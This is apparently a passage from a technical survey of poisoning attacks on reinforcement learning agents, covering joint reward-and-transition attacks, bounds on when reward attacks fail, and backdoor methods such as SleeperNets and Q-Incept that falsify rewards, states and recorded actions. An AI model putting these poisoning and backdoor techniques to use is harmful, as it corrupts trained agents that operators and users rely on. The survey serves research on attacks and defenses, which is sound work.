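Suppose x gives an immediate reward of 10 and the attacker can change both x and y. Making x always lead to L costs 1.6 and lowers the value of x to 10. Making y always lead to H costs 0.8 and raises the value of y to 9. To close the remaining gap of 1.1, which includes the margin, the attacker can cut the reward for x by 0.417 and raise the reward for y by 0.683. The changes to x and the changes to y then each cost 2.85, so the whole attack also costs 2.85 by this measure. The best attack on x alone costs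 15.7, and a pure reward attack split between x and y costs 17.85. No pure transition attack exists.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on the chain and the nine-state navigation task. They first fixed the reward in s₀ at −2.5 and raised the margin from 0 to 1, then fixed the margin at 0.1 and varied the reward in s₀ from −5 to 5. In both environments, the joint attack could have a much lower attack cost than a reward attack, a transition attack, or a non-target-only joint attack. Both joint attacks and the reward attack remained feasible at every margin.

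It follows from the definitions that the best joint attack can't have a higher cost than the best reward attack, because the joint attacker can leave the transitions unchanged. The experiments only show how much lower the cost is, which depends heavily on C_r and C_p.

### The choice of prices

Rakhsha and colleagues chose weights of 3 for rewards and 1 for transitions, which favors transition changes. With C_p = 1, an attacker can completely change where an action leads at a cost of at most 2. Changing the action's reward by 0.67 also has a cost of about 2, and this is a fairly small change in the chain, where one state has a reward of −2.5 and two others have 0.5.

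They report that other weights gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't give the figures. This can't be true for all weights. If the attacker can change only x in the small example and C_p is 1, changing rewards has the lower attack cost once C_r falls below about 0.22, so the best joint attack then changes only rewards. With both weights equal to 1, changing both rewards and transitions still helps when x gives an immediate reward of 10. The attack cost is then 6.3 for the joint attack and 11.9 for the reward attack.

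The cost formula also assumes that the attacker can change rewards and transitions independently. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may have less freedom. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay, for example, influenced both through the same messages, so they couldn't change one without the other. An attacker in that position can't use up the lower-cost change before starting on the other.

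A joint attack is guaranteed to exist only when rewards are unlimited, because the guarantee relies on the reward attack as a fallback. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with rewards between 0 and 1 in which changing only the rewards of non-target actions fails, so the attacker needs a second means of attack to succeed.

### Finding a joint attack

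The saving in cost comes with much more computation. The journal version gives these run times on the chain, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 127 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Both, non-target actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

The joint problem isn't convex, for the same reason the transition problem isn't, so Rakhsha and colleagues search for an approximate solution. They first compute a reward attack and a transition attack. They mix each one with the original environment in various proportions, which gives a set of partly poisoned rewards and a set of partly poisoned transitions. For every pair from the two sets, they hold the target actions fixed and solve the convex problem for the other actions. They then keep the attack that changes the environment least. Trying more pairs takes longer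 but can find an attack that needs smaller changes.

When no transition attack exists, this search has nothing to mix with the original transitions, so it never changes where the target actions lead. In the example where x gives an immediate reward of 10, the search would leave y's chance of reaching H at 0.6, and the best attack it could find by changing x and y would cost 7.85 instead of 2.85. The same thing happens on the chain when the margin exceeds 0.75, so the costs that Rakhsha and colleagues report for joint attacks there may be higher than necessary.

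The non-target-only version avoids the search because its optimization problem stays convex even when the attacker can change both rewards and transitions. It always has a solution, unlike a non-target-only transition attack. With 100 states, it took about twice as long as a reward attack, while the unrestricted joint attack took about 450 times as long as a reward attack.

### Joint attacks on an agent that learns online

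The attack with the lowest cost against a planning agent can have a higher total cost against an online learner. Suppose again that x gives an immediate reward of 10. The unrestricted attack changes both actions at a cost of 2.85 each, so it costs 2.85 in every round. The attack on x alone costs 15.7, but only in rounds when the agent tries x. If the agent tries x in 200 of 10,000 rounds, the attack on x costs 3,140 in total and the unrestricted attack costs 28,500. The attack on x has the lower total cost whenever the agent tries x in less than about 18% of rounds.

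Rakhsha and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of up to 100,000 steps on the chain and 500,000 on the navigation task. The unrestricted joint attack's total cost grew linearly with time, while the non-target-only version made the agents follow the target policy at a low average cost.

These simulations assume that the attacker can physically change the next state. In the harder case, which Rakhsha and colleagues left for future work, the attacker falsifies only what the agent sees and has to stay consistent with the real environment.

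### Falsifying records without knowing the probabilities

The black-box attack by Li and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is also a joint attack, because the attacker falsifies both the next states and the rewards in the agent's records. The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm. Li and colleagues say the attacker could learn which states are reachable by watching the agent before or during the attack.

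Here δ is the probability of replacing the true next state with a random reachable one, not Rakhsha and colleagues' δ. The attacker chooses the false rewards r̄ and a value of δ for each state-action pair to minimize

½ Σ (r̄ − r)² + (ρ/2) Σ δ²

where ρ is the price of transition changes relative to reward changes. The target action's Q-value must also exceed that of every alternative by a margin.

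Because the cost depends on the squares of the changes, the attacker usually combines the two methods instead of exhausting the lower-cost one first. Suppose x gives no immediate reward, the attacker changes only x, and ρ is 2. The best attack then cuts x's reward by 0.41 and sets δ to 0.55, which lowers x's apparent chance of reaching H from 0.8 to 0.63. Under Rakhsha and colleagues' cost formula, the attacker would change only the transitions.

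The attacker also has less power over transitions than in Rakhsha and colleagues' model. Even with δ = 1, x still appears to lead to H half the time, so changing its transitions can lower its value by at most 2.7. If x gives an immediate reward of 10, the attacker then has to cut that reward by 9.2 instead of 4.7. Applying the method to y would hurt the attacker, because it would lower y's chance of reaching H from 0.6 towards 0.5.

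#### How the attacker adjusts its plan

The attacker keeps three numbers for each state-action pair: a false reward, the Q-value it wants the agent to learn, and δ. It updates them after each batch of records, using the observed next states in place of the unknown probabilities. The false reward moves towards the value that makes the Bellman equation hold:

r̄(s,a) = Q̄(s,a) − γ · Σ P̄(s,a,s′) · Q̄(s′, π(s′))

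where Q̄ is the planned Q-value, P̄ the falsified transition probabilities and π the target policy. The attacker then adjusts the planned Q-values and δ to bring the false rewards closer to the real ones. If a target action isn't far enough ahead, a penalty pushes its planned Q-value up and those of the alternatives down. The penalty grows during the attack, so the margin gradually takes priority over keeping the changes small.

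Li and colleagues calculate the rewards from the Bellman equation because, if they penalized errors in it instead, the attacker couldn't estimate the penalty's gradient from the records without bias. The gradient of the squared error contains the product of two next-state probabilities, so an unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state and action, but each record contains only one.

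For any planned Q-values and any δ, including 0, some reward satisfies the equation. The attacker could therefore install the target policy by changing rewards alone, as in the tutorial's proof that a reward attack always exists. Falsifying next states as well can reduce the reward changes the attacker needs.

#### The maze experiment

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in one maze. Each move earned −1, entering a gray cell carried a penalty of −5, and moving down into the goal earned 10. The agent stayed in place with probability 0.7, and γ was 0.9. Without an attack, the agent would move right from the starting cell and avoid the gray cells. The attacker wanted it to move down and cross them, with a margin of 1.

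In results averaged over five runs, the agent learned to move down from the starting cell, as the attacker intended, and the Q-value of that move exceeded those of the other moves by the planned margin of 1. The attacker raised the reward for moving down there and lowered the reward for moving right. However, this setting was easier for the attacker than ordinary online learning, because the environment produced a record for every action in every state at each iteration, so the attacker never had to wait for the agent to visit a state before learning about it.

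The maze also limited what the attacker could do with transitions. If each move either succeeds, with probability 0.3, or leaves the agent where it is, the attacker can only raise the apparent chance of success towards 0.5. This can make moving down look better if the next cell has a higher value. But the attacker can't make moving right look less likely to succeed, even when that would help the attack.

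Li and colleagues varied ρ and found that a higher penalty on transition changes led to a lower δ and larger reward changes for moving down from the starting cell. This shows that the attacker can substitute one kind of poisoning for the other. But they didn't run a reward-only or transition-only attack for comparison, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of each kind or show how much falsifying next states reduced the attacker's total penalty. They also left open whether the algorithm converges in general.

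## When do reward attacks fail?

An attacker who changes only rewards can install any target policy if they can give each state-action pair any reward they like. Many attackers can't, because they may have to keep each change small to avoid notice, or keep every reward within the range the agent expects, such as 0 to 1. If the agent learns rewards from features that several actions share, the attacker can't change the reward for one action without changing the rewards for others. Any of these limits can make a reward attack impossible, or force the attacker to keep changing rewards for as long as the agent learns.

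### A limit on each change

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who can change each reward a Q-learning agent receives by at most Δ. The attacker succeeds if the agent's Q-values disagree with the target policy for only a finite number of steps on average.

As in the earlier bound on values, such changes can move a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that this also holds in the long run when the attacker varies its changes over time, so it can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Let G be the largest gap in any state between the Q-value of the best action and that of the target action, before the attack. The attack must fail if

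Δ < (1 − γ) · G/2

and Zhang and colleagues construct an attack that succeeds whenever

Δ > (1 + γ) · G/2

The agent still learns the true optimal policy despite the attack if Δ is below a second, lower threshold. This threshold has the same form as the first, but uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. If Δ lies between the two thresholds, the attacker may disrupt the agent's policy but can't make the agent learn the target policy.

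In the small example, G is 1.8 and γ is 0.9, so the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.09 and can succeed if Δ is above 1.71. The actual threshold is about 0.32, the change that produces a tie when the attacker can alter every reward. The lower threshold is too low because x and y lead to the same two states, so the attacker can't make everything after x worse while making everything after y better. The upper threshold is too high because it allows for changes in the values of later states, which the attacker would have to offset. Zhang and colleagues' attack leaves H and L alone, so here it needs to change the rewards for x and y by only slightly more than 0.9.

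The second threshold is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the first, or 19 times when γ is 0.9 and 199 times when γ is 0.99. For agents that look far ahead, the theory therefore does not settle whether attacks fail across a wide range of limits.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds on a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. The attack must fail if the attacker's limit is below 0.0069 and can succeed if it is above 0.132. In simulations, attacks also succeeded with a limit of 0.1, the smallest they tested, which confirms that the upper threshold isn't tight.

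Larger gaps between actions raise both thresholds, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards that separate good actions from bad ones. Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the thresholds by 10, but this would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same. If the attacker could change each reward by 5% of its normal range, that limit would also grow tenfold.

### Adapting to the agent's progress

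The attack behind the upper threshold is open-loop and gives each state-action pair a fixed false reward. A closed-loop attack, which adapts to the agent's Q-values, is faster, but it can't succeed below the lower threshold because the limit on how far Q-values can move applies to every sequence of reward changes.

A fixed false reward has no effect until the agent tries the action it belongs to. An agent with two actions that chooses at random in 10% of steps moves against its current preference with probability 0.05. The chance that it does so four times in a row is about 1 in 160,000. In a long chain of states, the attacker may therefore wait very long for the agent to reach the far end.

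The adaptive attacker makes each false reward just large enough that a single update ranks the action it wants above the others. It uses these rewards to steer the agent to the target state farthest from the start and teach it the target action there. It then does the same for the next target state, without undoing the target actions it has already taught. The attack is guaranteed to be fast only if there are few target states, because with two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state can multiply part of the bound on the attack's duration by 20.

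On the five-state chain, the adaptive attack took an average of 30.4 steps with Δ = 1, which allows a single change as large as the reward for reaching the goal. The fixed attack took about 9,430 steps with Δ = 0.2. The limits differ, so these results aren't directly comparable, but raising the limit helped the best fixed attacks only slightly. With Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones. Adapting therefore helps mainly when the attacker can make large changes.

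### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Anshuka Rangi and colleagues, limits both the true and the false rewards to values between 0 and 1. The attacker also leaves the target actions alone, as in the earlier non-target-only attacks.

Under these rules, no reward attack works in the small example, because action x already has a reward of 0 and the attacker can't lower it. The transition attack on x still works. When x had an immediate reward of 10 and rewards had no limits, only the reward attack was possible.

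Rangi and colleagues prove their result with an MDP that has two states and two actions. Episodes last two steps, and there is no discounting. Staying keeps the agent where it is, and moving takes it to the other state:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay at every step. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it moves first and then stays, it earns the reward the attacker sets for moving, plus 0.6 in the second step. Even if the reward for moving is 0, moving is better by 0.1. To make staying better, the attacker would have to lower that reward below −0.1, which the rules forbid.

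The limits on rewards wouldn't protect this MDP if the attacker could also change the rewards for target actions. The attacker could then set the reward to 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. This would make the target policy optimal in any MDP, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. A smaller change is enough in the two-state example. If the attacker raises the reward for staying in state 1 to 0.31 and cuts both rewards for moving to 0, staying twice earns 0.62, while moving first earns 0.6.

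But the attacker would then have to add 0.06 at both steps of every episode that starts in state 1, even after the agent had adopted the target policy. The total reaches 1,200 after 10,000 such episodes and keeps growing. The attack fails only in the sense that the average amount added per episode can't fall to zero. This is less of a problem for an attacker who can edit a dataset once than for one who has to interfere throughout training.

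### Replacing the agent's actions

Rangi and colleagues also consider attacks that replace the agent's actions, again only non-target ones. This distorts the transitions the agent learns, because the agent attributes the replacement action's outcome to the action it chose.

An attacker who can set transition probabilities freely has more options. Rangi and colleagues describe this as replacing the agent's action with any action, including ones that don't exist in the environment. In the small example, the transition attack has to lower x's chance of reaching H to 0.589. Replacing x with y every time lowers it only to 0.6, so the two actions look identical and the agent has no reason to prefer y.

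Rangi and colleagues call an attacker who controls transitions strictly stronger than one who replaces actions, but this is true only of control over the next states, because replacing an action also changes the reward. Suppose x has an immediate reward of 10, so that no transition attack exists, and a third action z has a reward of 0 and always leads to L. If the attacker replaces x with z, x appears to be worth 0 while y is still worth 5.4, so action manipulation succeeds.

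Action manipulation alone fails in the two-state MDP. When the agent tries to move from state 1, the attacker can let it move, and it earns 1 and then 0.6 by staying. If the attacker makes it stay instead, it earns 0.5 over the two steps, which only ties with the target policy. More generally, action manipulation cannot make other actions look worse than the worst action available, so it fails whenever the target action is the worst in some state, assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards.

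#### Using both at once

An attacker that can both replace actions and change rewards always succeeds if every target action has a positive average reward. Whenever the agent picks a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The next state then doesn't depend on the agent's choice, which affects only the immediate reward. In state 1, trying to move and then staying earns a total of 0.25, while staying twice earns 0.5. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance.

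The small example doesn't meet the requirement for positive rewards. Both x and y have a reward of 0, so this attack would only produce another tie.

As with the earlier attacks on online learners, the cost depends on how often the agent deviates from the target policy. If the agent's regret after T episodes is of order √T, so is the number of deviations. For each deviation, the attacker replaces one action and changes the reward by at most 1, so the total cost is also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

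Rangi and colleagues show that an attack needs total corruption of at least order √T to succeed against every efficient learner. Their argument uses BARBAR-RL, a learning algorithm by Yifang Chen and colleagues whose regret is of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption of rewards and transitions. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the agent's average regret per episode still tends to zero. The agent therefore stays close to the true best policy, and the attacker can't make it follow a worse one.

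If rewards are unbounded, changing rewards alone is enough, again with an attack cost of order √T. The attacker doesn't have to learn the transition probabilities here either. It estimates the average rewards and penalizes each non-target action enough to outweigh any later advantage the action could bring. In state 1 of the two-state MDP, with a margin of 0.1, this means a false reward of −0.6 for moving, once the attacker's estimates are accurate. An attacker who knew where each action led could use −0.2. Neither value is possible when rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

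### When actions share features

The attacks described so far assume that the agent can learn a separate reward for each state-action pair. In large environments, agents usually generalize from features instead. In a linear MDP, a simple model of this, each state-action pair has a list of d numerical features, φ(s,a), and its reward is a weighted sum φ(s,a) · θ, where θ is the list of weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

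Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker who can change rewards only by changing the weights assigned to features. Changing one weight changes the reward for every action with that feature.

Suppose a website chooses one of three articles to recommend, and each choice is a separate one-step episode:

| Article | Sport | Politics | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
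| Politics | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose a website recommends one of three articles, about sport, politics, or an equal mix of the two, and predicts each article's reward from a weight for each topic. An attacker who wants the website to recommend the sport article can lower the weight on politics, which makes the other two articles look worse. But no choice of weights can make the mixed article better than both of the others, because its reward is always their average. If the website learned a separate reward for each article, the attacker could make the mixed article best by lowering the rewards for the other two.

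#### A test for attackability

To tell these cases apart, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε. The weights have to satisfy three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- The target actions keep their original rewards in those states.
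- The length of θ†, the square root of its sum of squares, is at most √d.

In longer episodes, each step has its own weights. The attacker doesn't change the transitions, so Q-values are linear in the weights, and the limit on the weights' length is a convex quadratic constraint. The problem is therefore convex, and standard solvers can find the best margin, ε*.

In the article example, d is 2. If the target is the sport article, its reward of 0.4 fixes the weight on sport, and the attacker can lower the weight on politics to about −1.36. The mixed article's reward is then about −0.48, so ε* is about 0.88. If the target is the mixed article, the best the attacker can do is make all three rewards 0.5, so ε* is 0.

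If ε* is positive, the environment is attackable. The attacker reports the rewards implied by the false weights when the agent takes a non-target action or reaches a state the target policy never visits, and reports the true rewards otherwise. The target policy then looks best by a fixed margin, so the attacker's average cost tends to zero, as in the earlier attacks on online learners.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust if ε* is zero or negative. They prove by contradiction that attacks with a slowly growing total cost fail there. Suppose such an attack made the agent follow the target policy in almost every episode. The agent would take the target actions so often that the false rewards would barely affect its estimates for them. To keep choosing those actions, it would also have to rate them at least as highly as the alternatives. Its estimates would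 then provide weights that satisfy the conditions with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative. If ε* is exactly zero, the attacker can at best create a tie, but by definition success requires the target actions to be strictly better.

#### What "intrinsically robust" means

The proof covers one learning algorithm, a version of LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values from features and adds a bonus for uncertain actions. An environment counts as attackable only if the attacker can succeed against every learner with slowly growing regret, so a single learner that withstands the attack makes the environment robust, though other learners in it might still be vulnerable. Unlike standard LSVI-UCB, the version in the proof shrinks its estimated weights towards zero more strongly as training goes on, and its regret bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

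The result also depends on counting an attack as successful only if it makes the target action strictly best in every state the target policy visits, at every step of the episode. If the attacker fails in just one of these states, the environment counts as robust, even if the attack works in all the others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to attackers who would accept any of several actions in a state, but only if all the acceptable policies visit the same states.

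Robustness therefore depends on the attacker's target policy. The website is robust against an attacker who wants it to recommend the mixed article, but not against one who wants the sport article recommended.

Whether a reward attack fails can also depend on where episodes start. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their test gives Rangi and colleagues' two-state MDP a best margin of −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. This result assumes that false rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that some episodes start in state 2. If every episode started in state 1, the target policy would never visit state 2, so the attacker could also cut the reward for staying there to 0. Moving to state 2 first would then earn nothing, and the attack would succeed. Rangi and colleagues don't allow this cut, because they protect the target action's reward in every state.

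Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also connect their test to the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues, by giving each state-action pair its own feature and limiting the change to each reward. The two criteria differ slightly, because Zhang and colleagues count the steps the agent takes to adopt the target policy and let the attacker keep changing the rewards for target actions afterwards. In the small example, the attack of Zhang and colleagues works for any limit above 1.71, but an attacker who can change only x needs a limit above 1.8.

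### Tests on learned representations

Few realistic environments are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features that make an environment approximately linear. Different training runs on the same task give different features, so some representations had a positive ε* and others didn't. For each of three control tasks, they collected 100 representations of each kind and attacked agents in them for up to 20,000 episodes.

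In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards instead of forwards. In Mountain Car, the attacker wanted the car to climb the wrong hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pendulum out to the side instead of balancing it upright.

They judged each attack in two ways. They fitted a straight line to the attacker's total cost over the first 500 time steps and checked whether the later cost stayed below it. They also checked whether the agent learned the target behavior. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction:

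| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost slowed | Predicted vulnerable: behavior learned | Predicted robust: cost didn't slow | Predicted robust: behavior not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the environments predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95% of those predicted to be robust, depending on the task and the measure.

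The results for robust environments are weaker evidence than they appear, because the attack and the prediction came from the same optimization problem. When that problem has no solution with a positive margin, it's not surprising that an attack built from it fails. A different attack might have done better, although in theory no attack can succeed against every learner while changing the rewards only a little, if the environment really is a linear MDP.

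The predictions also concern the representation and need not hold for the original environment. Some representations of Half-Cheetah were labeled vulnerable and others robust, so the labels don't describe Half-Cheetah itself. To get enough of each kind, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some training runs early and tuned the settings by hand. They acknowledge that the test may offer no guarantee for the original environment, although they write in their conclusion that it accurately predicted attack success there.

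The test is most sensitive to errors in the features, which CTRL has to learn. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated artificial linear MDPs and added noise to see how often it changed the sign of ε*, and therefore the prediction. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign. Noise in the reward weights rarely did when ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, but when ε* was closer to zero, the sign stayed the same in only 60% of cases at the highest noise level. Even a little noise in the features often changed the sign.

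## What have experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents shown?

Most of the theory so far concerns MDPs small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Deep reinforcement learning agents use neural networks instead, so they can handle inputs such as video game images or a robot's joint angles. Each update to the network changes the agent's estimates for many states, so a false reward in one state can affect the estimates for others, and genuine rewards elsewhere can undo its effect. The attacker also usually can't calculate the agent's Q-values or the environment's transition probabilities.

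Experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents broadly agree with the theory. Reward attacks work well when the attacker can report very large rewards, but often fail when rewards must stay within their normal range. In that case, attackers can still succeed by also falsifying the state that follows an action. Fewer experiments have tested transition attacks, however, and comparisons between the two kinds of attack don't test them under equal conditions.

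### A few large reward changes

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker that sees each state, action and reward during training. The attacker doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm or how the environment works, and can't store enough data to find out. It tries to make the best policy the agent finds during training earn as little reward as possible, without steering the agent toward a particular policy.

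The simplest attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times. This usually achieves little. If every episode has the same length, the attack lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount on average, so the best policy doesn't change.

In their two better attacks, the attacker first generates a random policy. In "action evasion", the attacker penalizes the agent for actions close to the ones this policy would choose. In a maze, for example, the agent learns to avoid one arbitrary direction at each position, and at some junction that direction may be the only way out. In "action inducing", the attacker penalizes all actions except those close to the policy's choices, so the agent learns to follow the random policy.

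Both resemble the non-target-only attacks on small MDPs, because the attacker changes rewards only for actions it wants the agent to avoid. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, agents rarely took the penalized actions after the first few rounds of training, so the attacker then had few rewards left to change.

Xu, Zeng and Singh tested the attacks on six learning algorithms across eight simulated tasks. They limited the share of training steps in which the attacker could change the reward, the size of each change, and the total change per episode. The table shows results for Hopper, the task with the one-legged robot, and for SAC and TD3, two common algorithms for controlling robots. Each figure is the score of the best policy the agent learned, averaged over ten runs:

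| Agent and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

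Action evasion stopped both agents from learning to hop by changing the reward in 2% of steps. Action inducing was less effective at 2% than at 1%, but its scores varied widely between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

The attacker changes few rewards, but changes each of them a lot. In Hopper, each change is 25, while the difference between the best and worst policies averages 4 per step. In the other tasks, each change is 3.3 to 6.7 times the corresponding difference. But averaged over all of training, the 2% attack on Hopper changes the reward by at most 0.5 per step. Whether the attack counts as small therefore depends on whether the budget limits the largest single change or the total change.

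Xu, Zeng and Singh chose large changes to the reward because small ones might not influence learning at all. When they varied the size of the penalty in tasks with a limited set of actions, small penalties had little effect, larger ones had more, and beyond a certain size the effect levelled off. This matches the theory of small MDPs, in which a penalty only has to outweigh the advantage of the action it discourages.

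The limit on the total change per episode was loose in some tasks. In MountainCar the limit was 200, while the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies was 100. In Acrobot the limit was 500 and the difference was 400. Xu, Zeng and Singh nevertheless say they kept the limit below this difference. Even so, the attacks sometimes failed, for instance against one type of agent in LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land.

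### Rewards that cancel the future

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses reward poisoning to install a backdoor. The attacker has broken into the computer on which the agent trains, so it can read every state, action and reward, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. After each episode, before the agent learns from it, the attacker adds a trigger to the states in a small share of the steps and changes the rewards. The attack succeeds if the trained agent takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise performs as well as an unpoisoned one.

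Earlier backdoor attacks, such as TrojDRL, gave a fixed reward of c for taking the target action in a triggered state and −c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that such attacks can fail no matter how large c is, partly because another action may lead to future rewards that are worth more.

SleeperNets removes the future from the calculation. If the agent takes action a in a triggered state and moves to s′, the attacker aims to set the reward to

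1 − γ · V(s′) if a is the target action, and −γ · V(s′) otherwise

The subtracted term cancels the reward the agent expects afterwards, so the target action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The tutorial's proof that a reward attack always exists uses the same idea. The SleeperNets attacker doesn't know V(s′), so it estimates this value from the rewards in the rest of the episode. It also adjusts the reward for the step before the trigger so that the change doesn't affect the values of ordinary states.

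In the small example, suppose the trigger appears in state D and the target action is y. Since H is worth 10, the attacker subtracts 9 from the reward whenever the agent moves to H. Q(D,x) is then 0 and Q(D,y) is 1, so the agent chooses y. The reward for x can now be −9, although every genuine reward is 0 or 1.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six tasks, including two Atari games, bitcoin trading and merging onto a highway. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. When the trigger appeared, the agents took the target action 100% of the time in all six tasks, averaged over three runs. They also earned at least 96.5% as much reward as unpoisoned agents. A version of TrojDRL that only changes states and rewards succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the task.

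The attacker needed to poison only 0.5% of steps in Highway Merge and 0.001% in the Atari game Breakout, where it stopped poisoning whenever the attack was working perfectly. However, Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward changes can become arbitrarily large, which could reveal the attack.

### Why bounded rewards required a different method

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards between −5 and 6 in the Atari game Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A defender can catch these attacks by checking for rewards outside the normal range. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards, which can remove the attacker's changes even if nobody is looking for an attack.

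If the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1 in the small example, its best option in the triggered state is to report 1 for y and 0 for x. This raises Q(D,y) from 5.4 to 6.4, but Q(D,x) is still 7.2. The agent therefore prefers x whatever rewards the attacker reports there.

The shortfall can be much larger when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Rathbun and colleagues give an example in which the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The other action is worth 9 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, but the attacker can add only 1 to the target action's value in either case.

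A stronger version of TrojDRL makes the agent take the target action more often during training. This doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still experiences the action's real consequences, so the action's value doesn't change.

The new attack, Q-Incept, therefore falsifies the recorded action as well. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent took an action with a good expected outcome. It adds the trigger to the state and replaces the recorded action with the target action, so the agent learns that the target action leads to good results. Where a non-target action had a bad expected outcome, the attacker adds the trigger, leaves the action unchanged and reports the lowest reward it can. To tell these steps apart, the attacker trains its own neural network to estimate Q-values from the agent's genuine experience.

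In the small example, suppose the agent chooses x in D and reaches H. The attacker changes the record to show that the agent saw the trigger, chose y and reached H. If all the triggered records for y are altered records of x, y appears to lead to H 80% of the time. With a reported reward of 1, y is worth 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, which is more than the 7.2 for x. Every reported reward stays between 0 and 1.

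Q-Incept doesn't change the environment, but the agent learns the wrong transition probabilities for the target action, which makes this a joint attack on the agent's records. It gives the target action the consequences of better actions. Rangi and colleagues' attack for bounded rewards does the reverse, giving the other actions the target action's consequences.

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL while keeping all rewards within the range the attacker had observed. The table shows how often PPO agents took the target action when the trigger appeared, averaged over five training runs. CAGE-2 simulates defending a computer network.

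| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

In Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded every time when it could use any reward and poisoned 0.5% of steps. When its rewards had to stay within the task's normal range, it almost never worked, even with 10% of steps poisoned. All the rewards in this task are positive, so an attacker limited to that range can't penalize the agent for ignoring the target action.

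The differences between tasks also fit the earlier point about action gaps. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, and all three attacks succeeded with bounded rewards. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game, and both older attacks nearly always failed when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of steps. However, their success rate was about 45% when the attacker poisoned only 0.1%. The theory of small MDPs doesn't explain why more poisoning would make these attacks less successful.

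Rathbun and colleagues also ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without replacing any actions. The attacker used the same method to choose which steps to poison and the same bounded rewards, but the success rate fell from 93% to below 5%. Most of the attack's success in that task therefore depended on the false actions.

Daze, the simulator attack described earlier, goes further and installs a backdoor without any access to the agent's rewards.

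### Changing the environment during training

*Transferable Environment Poisoning*, by Xu and colleagues, proposes a transition attack in which only the attacker uses deep learning. The victim agents keep tables of values or estimate values from complete episodes. They cross a hilly grid, where the difference in height between two cells determines how likely a move between them is to succeed. The attacker changes the heights at intervals during training to make the agent take a different path. The paper measures success as the share of the attacker's chosen states in which the agent takes the action the attacker wants.

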